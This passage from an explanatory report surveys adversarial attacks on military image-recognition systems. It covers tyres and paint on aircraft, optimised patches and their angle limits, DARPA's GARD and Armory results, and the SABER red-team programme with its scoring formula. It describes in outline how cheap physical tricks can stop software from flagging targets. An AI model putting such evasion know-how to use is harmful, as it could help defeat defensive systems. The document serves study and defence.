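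Tyres probably also keep working better than optimised patches when the viewing direction changes, since they don't depend on a precise arrangement. Optimised patches tend to work best from the front. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested 30 printed patches in 540 phone photographs, taken 3 to 9 metres away, at five light levels and from all angles in front of the patch. Detectors with defences scored 30 to 50 per cent lower within 30 degrees of straight ahead than at other angles, and the attacks weakened as the light got brighter. The test used visible light, so the effect of brightness doesn't carry over to thermal cameras. Weather still affects the crude measures, because tyres and dark paint depend on the sun for much of their thermal contrast.

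The two approaches differ most in their effect on human viewers. The false bridge near Kherson could deceive a person reading a radar image. Tyres can't hide a bomber from a person, and outside analysts recognised the aircraft from commercial satellite pictures. But an armed force that uses software to sort thousands of images may have people look only at the ones the software flags. If tyres stop the software from flagging an image, no analyst will see it.

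The consequences of failure also differ. If the tyres don't work, the bomber is about as exposed as before, apart from the fire risk that Militarnyi raises. But if a computed patch that worked on a surrogate model fails in the field, a person who relied on it to cross open ground has taken a risk they would otherwise have avoided.

Moore's main point was that if the software's owner takes six months to retrain a model to handle tyres, the opponent can put something else on the wings the next day and break it again. Gregory Allen, who chaired the CSIS panel, cited a colleague's view that models used in Ukraine need weekly updates because Russian tactics change weekly. Central Command planned a trial for October 2024 in which five groups of its staff would use tools from five vendors, chosen from about 100, to label images and retrain models without help from engineers. The main criterion was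 ease of use. Fast retraining would help against tyres, which anyone can photograph and label, but less against a pattern that the software's owner has never recorded.

### What DARPA has tested

In February 2019, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), a programme to develop defences that each work against broad categories of attack instead of a single one (DARPA, 2019). As an example of such an attack, it cited a stop sign that researchers had altered so that software took it for a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit. Intel led one team with the Georgia Institute of Technology and described the effort as lasting four years. According to DARPA's *GARD*, the programme's public products include a testbed called Armory, a toolbox of attacks and defences, and APRICOT, a data set for studying physical patches.

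The Armory team has published some results for radar, though not for military targets. *So2Sat Multimodal Image Classification Baseline Evaluation* covers a network that classifies civil satellite scenes from optical and SAR images together. The network classified 58.3 per cent of 1,000 test images correctly. A digital patch covering 5 per cent of the image cut accuracy to zero, whether it was in the SAR channel alone or the optical channel alone. With a defence, accuracy was 55.6 per cent without an attack and still zero under attack. The fused thermal and visible detector described earlier lost far less accuracy when researchers attacked only one of its sensors, so a second sensor protects some networks much more than others.

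Results on ordinary overhead photographs were little better for the defender. In Armory's *xView Object Detection Baseline Evaluation (Updated July 2021)* (2021), the undefended detector's average precision fell from 28.4 per cent to between 7.1 and 19.3 per cent under six patch attacks. The defended detector scored 23.2 per cent without an attack and did worse than the undefended one under four of the six. Armory publishes these results as baselines, so they don't show the best defences GARD produced.

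In March 2024 Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office responsible for GARD, said the programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and passed some of them to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports his remarks and a budget request of $10 million for fiscal 2024, with no further money for 2025. Turek illustrated the threat with a sticker that makes software label a tank as a school bus, but he did not report a trial. GARD's published results do not appear to include a test on a fielded military recogniser.

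DARPA's next programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is meant to run such tests. It pays a team to attack AI systems that the US military could field within one to three years, using physical objects, cyber intrusion and electronic warfare as well as adversarial examples. According to DARPA's *SABER*, the risks "remain largely unknown" because researchers usually test these attacks in simulation or under controlled conditions, and nobody has demonstrated them in operational settings. DARPA has an interest in stressing this uncertainty because it is asking for money, but the lack of published SAR flight tests supports its claim.

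Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, set out a 24-month plan with two nine-month exercises. In the first, the attackers try to slow an autonomous ground vehicle, and in the second they try to make a drone fail its mission. Bastian, who manages the programme, proposed to score the attackers by

$$R=\frac{1}{\theta_P P+\theta_T T+\theta_C C}$$

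where *P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing the attack on a common scale, and the weights θ add up to one. Suppose the weights are equal and a vehicle that normally averages 20 kilometres an hour slows to 8 under an attack with *T* and *C* of 0.5. Then *P* is 0.4 and *R* is 2.1. A weaker attack that slows the vehicle only to 16, but with *T* and *C* of 0.1, scores 3.0. By this measure a cheap, crude trick can beat a sophisticated pattern, which academic success rates never show. The plan calls for *R* to rise by 40 per cent over the baseline by the last experiment of each exercise.

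According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the exercises will compare attackers with different levels of access, from full knowledge of the model to almost none, and will require attackers to consider several sensors at once. That would address two of the largest gaps in the academic work. Both test systems can carry thermal cameras, and one of Bastian's slides sketches an attack that uses a decoy and camouflage against infrared target recognition. The published plans list radar among the ground vehicle's sensors but don't mention SAR images. Improving the tested systems' defences is outside the programme's scope.

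In February 2026, almost a year after the plan, DARPA awarded $3.9 million to BAE Systems (*BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) and $4.7 million to Lockheed Martin (award notice copied by BidPulsar, 2026). In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. If the programme's 24 months began with the February awards, it would end in early 2028.

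No SABER results appear to be public, and they may stay that way because the programme is classified Secret, staff need clearance to attend the exercises, and DARPA must approve any publication. Other armed forces have similar reasons for secrecy. An opponent could use a published camouflage success to retrain its recogniser, or a published recogniser failure to decide what to build. The same reasons apply to results from combat. Only the users of Storm Shadow could learn whether tyres ever misled the missile, and only if they recorded images from its seeker.
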